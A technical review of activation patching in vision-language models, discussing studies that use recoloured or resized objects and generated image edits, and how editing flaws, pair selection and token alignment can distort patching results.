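| Weakest Gaussian noise | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.792 |
| Strongest Gaussian noise | 0.345 | 0.599 | 0.488 |

This is weak evidence against NOTICE, which repainted a masked region instead of redrawing the whole image. V-SEAM also uses inpainting, so the two methods are more similar than the criticism suggests. A high score also does not mean that an edit is clean, because weak noise scores almost as high as the local edit, and an editor that changed nothing would score 1.

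Wang and colleagues patched the models layer by layer and found three overlapping stages. The models process the image in layers 0 to 5, connect it with the question in layers 6 to 15, and then rely mainly on the words of the question. Information about objects reaches those words earlier (roughly layers 5 to 10) than information about attributes and relations (roughly layers 9 to 15).

At the last token, the effect of attention peaks in an earlier layer than the effect of the MLP blocks. In LLaVA, attention peaks at layer 16 and the MLP blocks at layer 18. In InstructBLIP, the peaks are at layers 13 and 23. Wang and colleagues also read these layers with the logit lens, which converts a state from the middle of the model into scores for the next word. In LLaVA, the top words were clues such as "ski" and "woman" in the important attention layers, and "yes" and "no" in the MLP layers.

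Their measure has a weakness. It is the change in the logit of the correct answer alone:

effect = patched logit of the correct answer − corrupted logit of the correct answer

Unlike the logit difference, this measure also increases when a patch raises the logits of "yes" and "no" equally. Some of the layers that stand out may therefore support yes/no answers in general and have little to do with the car's colour.

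V-SEAM tested individual attention heads by replacing one head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer, rather than by patching between the paired images, and measuring how the probability of the correct answer changed. It calls heads "positive" if replacing them most reduced that probability on questions the model had answered correctly, and "negative" if replacing them most increased it on questions the model had got wrong. Positive heads varied with the type of question, but in LLaVA the same three negative heads, in layers 29, 30 and 31, appeared for every type.

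Strengthening the positive heads and weakening the negative ones raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7 to 89.5 per cent. This figure is optimistic because the researchers had chosen the heads using the same questions. When they chose them using a random tenth of the questions, the gain was about half as large. On POPE, a separate test of whether models report absent objects, accuracy rose by about 1 to 2 percentage points.

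NOTICE and V-SEAM both studied the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, yet none of the 21 LLaVA heads in NOTICE's table appears among V-SEAM's ten strongest positive or negative heads for any task. The studies also used different questions and ways of measuring a head's importance, so the image pairs can't be the only reason. Researchers who want to reuse a published list of "important heads" should first repeat the measurement on the new task.

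### Colour and size without a generator: Visual CounterFact

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, did not use image generators. Their dataset, Visual CounterFact, shows familiar objects with an unfamiliar colour or size, such as a blue strawberry, so that the image conflicts with a model's prior knowledge, in this case that strawberries are red.

They needed objects with a typical colour. They took some from a survey in which participants had listed the properties of everyday objects, keeping those for which at least 30 per cent had named the same colour. GPT-4o suggested typical colours for further objects. For each object, they retrieved three photographs on a white background, and GPT-4o scored these for colour, realism and whether they showed the right object. This left 575 objects.

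To choose an unusual colour, they asked LLaVA-NeXT, another VLM, for the object's colour and picked at random from the five common colours it ranked least likely. They excluded colours too similar to the original, such as orange for a red object. SAM 2 then outlined the object, and a program changed the hue of the pixels inside the outline while keeping their saturation and brightness. Grey and black objects needed hand-written rules.

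This is nearly ideal for a minimal colour pair, because only the strawberry's hue changes and no generator leaves traces. The drawback is that the background is plain white instead of a realistic scene.

The size images are collages of two objects cut out of photographs. The objects' real sizes differ by at least a factor of ten, as with a strawberry and a fly. In the ordinary version, the strawberry measures 250 by 250 pixels and the fly 80 by 80, and the altered version swaps these sizes. Both objects stand on a dashed line so that the smaller one doesn't look further away. Both versions are composites, which works like a built-in control edit, but two objects change size at once, which changes many visual tokens.

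The finished set has 575 ordinary and 575 altered images for colour, and 877 of each for size. With the altered images, the models usually named the visible colour when asked about "this" strawberry, but had more trouble when asked about "most" strawberries. LLaVA-NeXT answered 84 per cent of the "most" questions about colour correctly with ordinary images, but only 38 per cent with altered ones.

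### Patching between a yellow banana and a blue one

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* uses these images to study the opposite mistake, in which a VLM is shown a blue banana and calls it yellow. The model may have failed to register the blue, or it may have registered it but answered from prior knowledge. The study compares these explanations in ten VLMs, using 493 colour pairs and, for some tests, 727 size pairs.

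The researchers first applied the logit lens to the last token at every layer and compared the scores for "blue" and "yellow". They defined the crossover as the first layer at which "blue" takes a stable lead. Its average position ranged from 36 to 71 per cent of the way through the model.

Near the crossover, the researchers copied states from the run on the yellow banana into the run on the blue one and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". They did this for 100 colour pairs in each of nine models. The last three columns show the percentage of answers that flipped.

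| Model | Depth of crossover | All tokens copied | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| InternVL2, 26B | 37% | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 40% | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 42% | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 52% | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 57% | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| InternVL2, 8B | 66% | 63 | 51 | 1 |
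| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 71% | 82 | 57 | 0 |

Copying only the last token's state, as is usual with text models, flipped just 0 to 1 per cent of the answers.

The figures for all tokens don't show that the crossover layer causes the decision, although the study presents them as proof. If a researcher replaces the states at every position in one layer with those from the run on the yellow banana, the later layers receive exactly what they received in that run, so the model must produce the same next word. This would be true at any layer, whether or not it played a special role. The remaining answers didn't flip because the model had already answered "yellow" for the blue banana or because it switched to a third word.

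In most models, copying the image tokens alone flipped nearly as many answers as copying everything. At that depth, later layers were still getting the colour from the image tokens. Copying the text tokens had almost no effect, probably because those layers could get "blue" from the image tokens again and undo the change.

Image tokens accounted for a smaller share of the flips in two models, the 7B version of Qwen2-VL (57 of 82) and the 8B version of InternVL2 (51 of 63). The researchers found no such gap in the larger versions and attribute the difference to scale. But the two smaller models also have the latest crossovers, so the researchers patched them at a greater relative depth, where more of the colour information may already have moved to the text. Patching every model at several depths would separate the two explanations.

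Last-token patching can fail at one layer of a VLM and work at a later one, so a failure supports conclusions only about the layer tested. The model computes its next word from the last token's final-layer state, so copying that state must reproduce the answer "yellow". Near the crossover, patching fails because the image tokens still encode a blue banana and later layers keep using them.

These results fit reasonably well with V-SEAM's stages. The study's examples patch LLaVA-1.5 at layer 12, which is within the range of layers where V-SEAM found that the model connects the image with the question.

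To test whether the models had encoded the blue, the researchers measured the distance between the states for the blue and yellow bananas before the crossover. The average distance was similar for pairs where the model answered "blue" and pairs where it answered "yellow", with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20 across the ten models. In the seven smaller models, a simple classifier could also recover the colour from a layer a tenth of the way through, about equally well in both groups. The logit lens, by contrast, showed a clear difference at the final layer. Models with a larger average lead for "blue" there succeeded more often (a rank correlation of 0.85), although this comparison includes only seven models.

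This is strong evidence that the colour was available inside the models even when they gave the wrong answer. Because the two banana images differ only in hue, the distance between the models' internal states for them must come from the colour or its consequences, such as how unusual a blue banana is. If the banana had been inpainted, the distance could also come from a redrawn stalk or smoother skin.

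The researchers also tried to make models rely more on the image by adding the average difference between altered and ordinary images to the states at every token. In InternVL2, this raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points at layer 3 but by at most 0.3 points at layer 26. The layer where the winning answer becomes visible is therefore not necessarily the best layer for influencing it.

### One altered image, two questions

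*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) also uses Visual CounterFact's colour images, but changes the question between runs instead of the image. With a picture of a blue strawberry, for example, one run asks what colour the strawberry is "here" (correct answer "blue") and the other asks what colour a strawberry is "usually" (correct answer "red").

The study tested five models from the Qwen, LLaVA and PaliGemma families. The models did well when asked about the visible colour, but only 18 to 56 per cent of their answers were correct when they were asked for the usual colour instead, such as red for a blue strawberry. The patching experiments include only images for which a model answered both questions as expected, which leaves at most 83 of the 469 images for the weakest model.

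Lietzow and colleagues patched only the last token, which worked because of the order of the input. In models such as LLaVA, the image comes before the question, and each token can use information only from the tokens before it, so the visual tokens are identical in both runs, whatever the question is. When the researchers copy the last token's state, the later layers can still use the image, but both runs contain the same blue strawberry, so it can't undo the patch as the blue banana did.

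The words "here" and "usually" still differ, so a patch can fail if it comes before the model has passed their meaning to the last token. Most of the effect accumulated over 7 to 16 layers, starting 52 to 76 per cent of the way through the model.

Copying a state from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed half of the answers at an earlier layer than copying in the reverse direction did. The gap was 3 layers in the larger Qwen model and 19 in LLaVA-NeXT. The researchers conclude from this that models follow the image by default and need extra computation to answer from memory.

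Between 2.5 and 4.8 per cent of the attention heads strongly influenced which colour the model gave. Setting their outputs to zero changed 68 to 96 per cent of the answers about the usual colour to the visible one, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of the answers about the visible colour. Some of these heads control where information flows, while others add the answer word directly.

In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the first group of heads shifts attention between the image and the text. In PaliGemma, the difference is in the information the heads read. This may be because PaliGemma's image tokens can use information from the question, so they can differ between the two runs.

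*Pixels Versus Priors* had already compared two questions about one altered image. Golovanevsky and colleagues calculated the average difference between the states for "this" and "most" and added it to the last token. This intervention switched about 92 per cent of the colour answers from the usual colour to the visible one, but only 46 to 57 per cent in the opposite direction. The asymmetry fits the idea that prior knowledge is harder to restore than to override.

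The two studies seem to disagree, however, about which answer comes first. When Golovanevsky and colleagues read the layers directly, models asked about "most" strawberries often favoured "red" before switching to "blue" in the late layers. Lietzow and colleagues found that the visual answer took effect first. Both can be true, because a state can favour "red" for several layers without determining the final answer. Reading a layer shows which word scores higher at that layer, while patching shows whether a copied state changes the final answer.

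When both runs use the same image, an editing artifact such as an odd edge or a smoothed surface is present in both, so it can't by itself explain why the answers differ. It can still affect the result indirectly, for example if an obviously edited strawberry makes the model rely less on the image.

The experiment shows how the model chooses between the image and its memory. Because both runs use the blue strawberry, it can't show which visual tokens represent blue or where the image encoder separates blue from red. The result may also depend partly on the wording, since the two questions differ in more than one word. A researcher can check this by repeating the experiment with other phrasings.

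The design also needs an object with a usual colour, such as a strawberry or a banana. A parked car doesn't have one, so the question of what colour cars usually are has no clear answer. To find where a VLM represents the car's colour, the researcher still needs one image with a red car and one with a green car.

### Which parts of the image drive the answer

*Arbitration Failure* copies all the image tokens, which shows that the colour information is somewhere in those tokens but not whether it is in the object's own tokens. Some studies have instead looked at where important attention heads attend.

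Wang and colleagues measured how much of the heads' attention falls inside the box around the relevant object. For LLaVA's positive heads, the share was 84 per cent in questions about animals and 87 per cent in questions about actions. For the negative heads, it was 7 and 16 per cent, with much of the rest on background such as grass or walls. NOTICE found no heads in LLaVA that picked out objects, but it looked only for heads that mattered in every task, whether the researchers changed the image or the text. That requirement may have excluded heads that specialise in finding objects.

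*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines images that contradict common knowledge and identifies a small set of attention heads that influence whether the model follows the image. Their attention also pointed to the image regions behind the visual answer more precisely than gradient-based methods, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

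Attention shows where a head gets its information, but not whether the answer depends on it. A researcher could test this more directly with Visual CounterFact's colour pairs by copying only the banana's tokens from the yellow image into the run on the blue one, then repeating the patch with only the background tokens. The background pixels are identical in both images, so if the second patch changes the answer, the encoder must have spread information about the banana's colour into the tokens around it.

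## How a flawed pair distorts a patching result

The original and recoloured bananas in Visual CounterFact differ only in colour, so a patch can transfer only the colour and its consequences. A generated edit may change more than was requested. For example, an edit that turns a car green may also move the kerb, make the paint too smooth and alter the door handles. Activation patching then copies the model's response to all of these changes at once.

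### What a patch carries across

At any layer and token, the difference between the two runs' internal states is a sum:

h_source − h_edited = T + D + G + L + I

T is the difference that a perfect repaint would cause. D comes from background drift, G from generator traces and L from leakage into other attributes. I stands for interactions, which appear only when several changes occur together. For example, a seam around the car may stand out against green paint but not against red. Nobody can measure T directly, because that would take a perfect repaint.

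Patching replaces the state from the edited run with the state from the source run, which amounts to adding the whole sum:

h_edited + (T + D + G + L + I) = h_source

If patching changes the answer back, the copied state contained information that differs between the two images and that later layers use. That information need not be about the target attribute. Suppose a VLM is given an image of a pedestrian crossing and asked, "Can I cross now?" An editor turns the signal from green to red, but also removes a car that was waiting at the line. If the model had treated the waiting car as a sign that crossing was safe, a patch could restore "yes" by bringing back information about the car.

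A flaw distorts the result only if the answer depends on it. A fast approximation of patching makes this explicit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, multiply the difference between two states by a gradient, g, which measures how much the logit difference responds to a small change in each entry of the state. Applied to the sum above, this gives:

effect ≈ g · T + g · D + g · G + g · L + g · I

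Drift adds almost nothing to the measured effect if it changes the state in a direction that barely affects the answer. Nikankin and colleagues take the absolute value of each effect before averaging over prompts, which suits their aim of finding every component that matters for a task. With edited images, this would stop random flaws from cancelling out, so a researcher should average the signed effects.

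The distance between two states has the same weakness as a patch, because it measures the combined effect of every difference between the images. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* acknowledges that its distance measure reflects overall divergence, and that even its classifiers may detect features correlated with the colour rather than the colour itself.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The question is "Is the car red?", and the control edit shows a regenerated red car.

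| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Source photograph, red car | 4.0 |
| Control edit, red car | 3.1 |
| Edited image, green car | −2.0 |
| Green car, with states copied from the photograph | 1.0 |
| Green car, with states copied from the control edit | 0.7 |

The photograph and the green edit differ by 6.0 points. Copying states from the photograph restores 3.0 of those points, or 50 per cent. The control edit lowers the clean value from 4.0 to 3.1 without changing the colour. If these effects are additive, the editing process accounts for 0.9 of the 6.0 points (15 per cent), and the colour and any leakage account for the other 5.1.

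The copied states might carry all of the editing process's 0.9 points or none of them, so its share of the restored points needn't be 15 per cent. If they carry all of them, only 2.1 restored points concern the colour, which is 41 per cent of 5.1. If they carry none, all the restored points concern the colour, which is 59 per cent of 5.1.

Copying the same states from the control edit raises the logit difference from −2.0 to 0.7, which is 2.7 of the 5.1 points, or 53 per cent. Assuming again that effects add, this shows that the 0.3 points missing in the comparison with the photograph came from the editing process. Leakage remains in both results, because the control edit doesn't reproduce it.

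### When the effects don't add up

The subtraction assumes that editing has the same effect on a red car as on a green one. To test this, the researcher needs an unflawed image of the green car, which can be made by shifting the hue in ordinary photo software. If the effects of editing and colour add, that image should score −1.1, which is 0.9 points above the generated green car. If it scores −1.8 instead, editing lowers the score by 0.9 points for the red car but only 0.2 for the green one. Colour then accounts for a difference of 5.8 points between the photographs and 5.1 between the generated images. Both figures are valid, so no single percentage describes the share due to editing.

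Adding also fails when the model has a second route to the answer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* shows this in an object-naming task with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small VLM. The researchers replaced the states at the words of the question with states from an image of a different object. The answer never followed the copied states with rendered shapes, and did so in only 3 per cent of cases with photographs, because the model was reading the object from the visual tokens.

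They then replaced the image with random noise and copied in the states of the question's words from the run on the original image. This time the copied states were enough to produce the right answer in every rendered example and 82 per cent of the photographs. These states already contained the information, but the model used it only when there was no competing answer from the image.

A bad edit could cause a milder version of this switch. If smeared paint makes the car hard to make out, the model may rely on the words of the question instead, and the patching map will show a route the model seldom uses on ordinary photographs. Subtracting the score of a control edit can't correct this error.

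Scores below 0 or above 1 can be a sign of such interactions, so researchers should keep them. *Pathways* clips its scores to the range from 0 to 1 because it attributes values outside that range to numerical instability when the gap between the two runs is tiny. That may be true of its pairs, but in a set of generated edits, clipping would remove a possible sign of these interactions.

### Selecting pairs by the model's answer

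V-SEAM keeps a pair only if the model answers correctly on the source image and gives a different answer on the edited one. Wang and colleagues argue, with good reason, that this makes the measured effect "both significant and meaningful". If a model answers "yes" for both the original car and the recoloured one, the colour change had no effect on its answer that a patch could restore.

However, the filter keeps any pair whose answer flips, whatever caused the flip. Suppose 100 of 1,000 edits contain a defect that pushes the model towards "no". If the answer flips for 60 per cent of the 900 sound pairs and 90 per cent of the defective ones, the filter keeps 540 sound pairs and 90 defective ones, so the defective share rises from 10 to 14 per cent. The bias is worse for an attribute that the model often overlooks. If only 20 per cent of the sound pairs flip, the filter keeps 180 of them and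 the same 90 defective ones, so a third of the kept pairs are defective.

*Pathways* requires a correct answer on both images, but this helps only if the labels are right. An editor told to change a red car's color might leave it red but blotchy. If the label comes from the instruction, a model that answers "no" to "Is the car red?" because of the blotches is still marked correct.

Selection also complicates comparisons between models. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) patched three VLMs as they judged whether an image and a question were safe together. Its dataset, SSU-Bench, includes 60 pairs of images in which an edit reverses the correct verdict on a fixed question, such as "Can I swim here now?" Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B each judged both images correctly in 25 pairs, and InternVL3-8B did so in 15. Qwen and Gemma had 17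 of these pairs in common, but InternVL shared only 10 with Qwen and 9 with Gemma. A difference between the models' patching results could therefore come partly from differences in which pairs were used.

Their filter also accepts very small gaps. A pair passes if the model gives the safe image a 0.51 probability of being safe and the unsafe image 0.49. A flaw that shifts the probability by 0.01 counts as half the effect, and the pair has as much weight in the average as one with a gap of 0.9.

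The remedy for selection bias is to verify the pairs before looking at the studied model's answers. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) also describes EDCT's count of changed pixels, which suits this because it doesn't depend on those answers. In V-SEAM, people inspected the edits before the answer filter was applied, but the filter can still raise the proportion of pairs with defects they missed.

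With a verified set, the researcher can report how many pairs flip and calculate one result for all of them:

overall score = sum of (patched − corrupted) / sum of (clean − corrupted)

Dividing the sums prevents a pair with a tiny gap from dominating the result. Someone who doesn't know the model's answers can also inspect samples of the pairs that flipped and the pairs that didn't. If the flipped pairs contain more defects, those defects probably caused some of the flips.

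### Which tokens to copy

Copying only the tokens of the edited region excludes most of the background drift. It also misses part of the target change, because the encoder spreads that change to other tokens.

SSU-Bench also has 57 pairs in which the image stays fixed and one word of the question changes, which allows a rough comparison with text. Copying the state of the changed word in the early layers restored nearly the whole effect, while copying the visual tokens of an edited region generally restored less. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues caution that the two sets use different instructions and images, so the type of edit may not be the only reason for the difference.

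The shortfall could come from spread through the encoder or from drift. In 46 of the 60 image pairs, the generative editor also changed the image outside the mask, and only the other 14 are identical there. The study doesn't report results for the two groups separately. If the answer filter kept both groups at the same rate, about six of the 25 pairs used for Qwen would be free of drift, too few for a reliable comparison.

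Copying all the visual tokens captures the spread but also transfers every flaw in the image. This was a minor concern in *Arbitration Failure*, whose pairs differ only in hue. In a pair from an instruction-based editor, the same patch would also replace the redrawn street.

It is therefore better to copy several sets of tokens and report the results side by side. For the red car in LLaVA-1.5, these sets could be the car's own 50 tokens, the 84 that include a one-patch margin, and the 492 outside that margin. Repeating the last patch with an image edited without paste-back shows how much drift adds to the spread of the edit.

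The number of copied tokens can itself affect the result. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* controls for this in a related experiment by setting the visual tokens that seemed to drive an answer to zero, then doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. A patching study can copy 50 random background tokens and compare the result with that of copying the car's 50.

In later layers, choosing which visual tokens to copy no longer helps. In SSU-Bench, copying the edited region lost almost all its effect before copying the final token became strongly effective. By then, the final token's single vector contains whatever the model has taken from the image, including any flaws that influence its verdict.

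Averaging across pairs can remove some of those flaws. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues calculated the average difference between safe and unsafe runs at the final token, leaving out the pair under test. They then added this average to that pair's unsafe run. In the later layers, this worked about as well as copying the pair's own state. With 24 other pairs, flaws that vary at random shrink to about a fifth of their usual size (1/√24). Flaws that always occur on the same side, such as generator traces in every unsafe image, would remain after averaging.

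### Moved objects and images of different sizes

If an edit moves a cup from the left of a plate to the right, the researcher can copy the tokens at both places together, which removes the cup from the right and restores it on the left. The rest of the table stays aligned, so this transfers fewer flaws than copying all the image's tokens.

Copying the cup's tokens to its new place is riskier. The encoder adds position information to each patch, so the copied tokens may still indicate "left". That information is the target when testing where the cup is, but an additional difference when testing what the object is. None of the patching studies described so far tests this kind of transfer. *Pathways* moves shapes and mirrors photographs, but it copies all the visual tokens at once.

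Nikankin and colleagues faced a harder version of the problem when they compared images with written lists of the same objects. They arranged the written prompts so that each position always held the same type of word, and discarded prompts that didn't fit. But no word in a list corresponds to a particular image patch, so they compared which parts of the model were active for the image and for the list, ignoring position. The same approach would work for moved objects, but it can't show where in the picture the information is.

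Some VLMs use more visual tokens for larger images. Suppose a model creates one token for every 32 by 32 pixels. A source photograph of 1,280 by 960 pixels becomes a grid of 40 by 30, or 1,200 tokens. The editor in Sun and colleagues' project returns an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which becomes a grid of 32 by 32, or 1,024 tokens. Token 200 is then the last one in the fifth row of the photograph, but the eighth one in the seventh row of the edited image. The words of the question also start 176 positions earlier in the edited run.

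The researcher has to compare the height and width of the two token grids after the model's own preprocessing, not just the total number of tokens, because a 40 by 30 grid has as many tokens as a 30 by 40 grid. If the dimensions differ, the simplest solution is to crop both images to the same frame and size before running the model. Copying states only at the words of the question, matched by their order, avoids the mismatch in the image, but those words still occupy different positions in the two runs.

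### Controls within the patching experiment

The most direct control is to patch between the source image and its control edit. Both show a red car, so any effect must come from the editing process or from accidental changes to the car. The researcher copies the same tokens at the same layers as in the main experiment and reports the change in logits rather than a normalised score. In the worked example, the gap between the photograph and the control edit is only 0.9, so normalising would magnify small errors. If a layer has a large effect in the main experiment and almost none in this control, the editing process is unlikely to explain the large effect.

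The question must also stay the same. In *Pathways*, listing the possible answers made Qwen3-VL-4B rely more on the question's wording when naming an object, although paraphrases didn't change the route. None of the patching studies described so far, including SSU-Bench, reports a patch between a source image and its control edit.

More studies have patched in both directions. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues looked for the first layer at which copying the final token's state restored more than half of the effect on average. For their image pairs, the results were:

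| Model | Layers in the model | Safe state into unsafe run | Unsafe state into safe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 44 | 45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 18 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 25 |

Agreement between the two patching directions makes the location more credible, but it can't rule out flawed images. Reversing the direction reverses the sign of the whole difference between the images, including drift and editing traces as well as the target change. A large disagreement is more informative because it suggests interactions or several routes to the answer.

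*Arbitration Failure* copied states only from the ordinary image, such as a yellow banana, into the altered one, such as a blue banana. No answer in the 900 patched samples changed from the usual colour to the altered colour, and the paper takes this to confirm that the effect runs in one direction. But states from a yellow banana wouldn't be expected to change the answer to "blue". Only the opposite patch, from the blue banana into the yellow one, could test that claim.

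None of these studies compares patching maps from two editors. Ding's comparison of Gemini and FLUX.2 covered answers and explanations, which can match even if the internal states differ. To run this control, a researcher would edit each photograph with both editors and keep only the photographs for which both edits pass the checks, since the two maps might otherwise differ because they came from different photographs. The researcher would then compare the effects layer by layer.

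*Pathways* compares rendered shapes with natural images. In every layer, it replaced the states at all the question's words with those from the other image in the pair. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B's answer then followed the copied states.

| Task | Rendered shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0% | 3% |
| Say how two objects are placed relative to each other | 98% | 91% |
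| Say where one object is in the image | 0% | 90% |

The results agree closely on the first two tasks but reverse on the third. No generator made these pairs, so generator traces can't explain the reversal. The researchers suggest that in cluttered scenes the model has to find the object before it can judge its position. The pairs also differ in construction, since the rendered ones move a single shape and the natural ones mirror the whole image. A disagreement between edited photographs and rendered scenes is therefore worth investigating, but doesn't by itself show that the edits are faulty. A rendered crowded street, with the same change as in the photograph, would be a fairer comparison than a shape on a white background.

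Plotting each pair's patching result against its measured drift needs no additional images. The simplest version fits a straight line:

score = a + b × drift

Here a estimates the score of a pair without drift, and b is the change in score as drift increases. If the car's tokens restore 60 per cent of the effect when drift is close to zero and 40 per cent when it is high, the average over all pairs will understate their role. Pairs with more drift may also show busier streets, so the researcher should compare scenes of similar complexity.

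None of the patching studies described so far includes such a plot. SSU-Bench already has the masks and image pairs needed to make one. Measuring the drift in its 46 imperfect pairs would use more of the data than comparing those pairs with the 14 clean ones.
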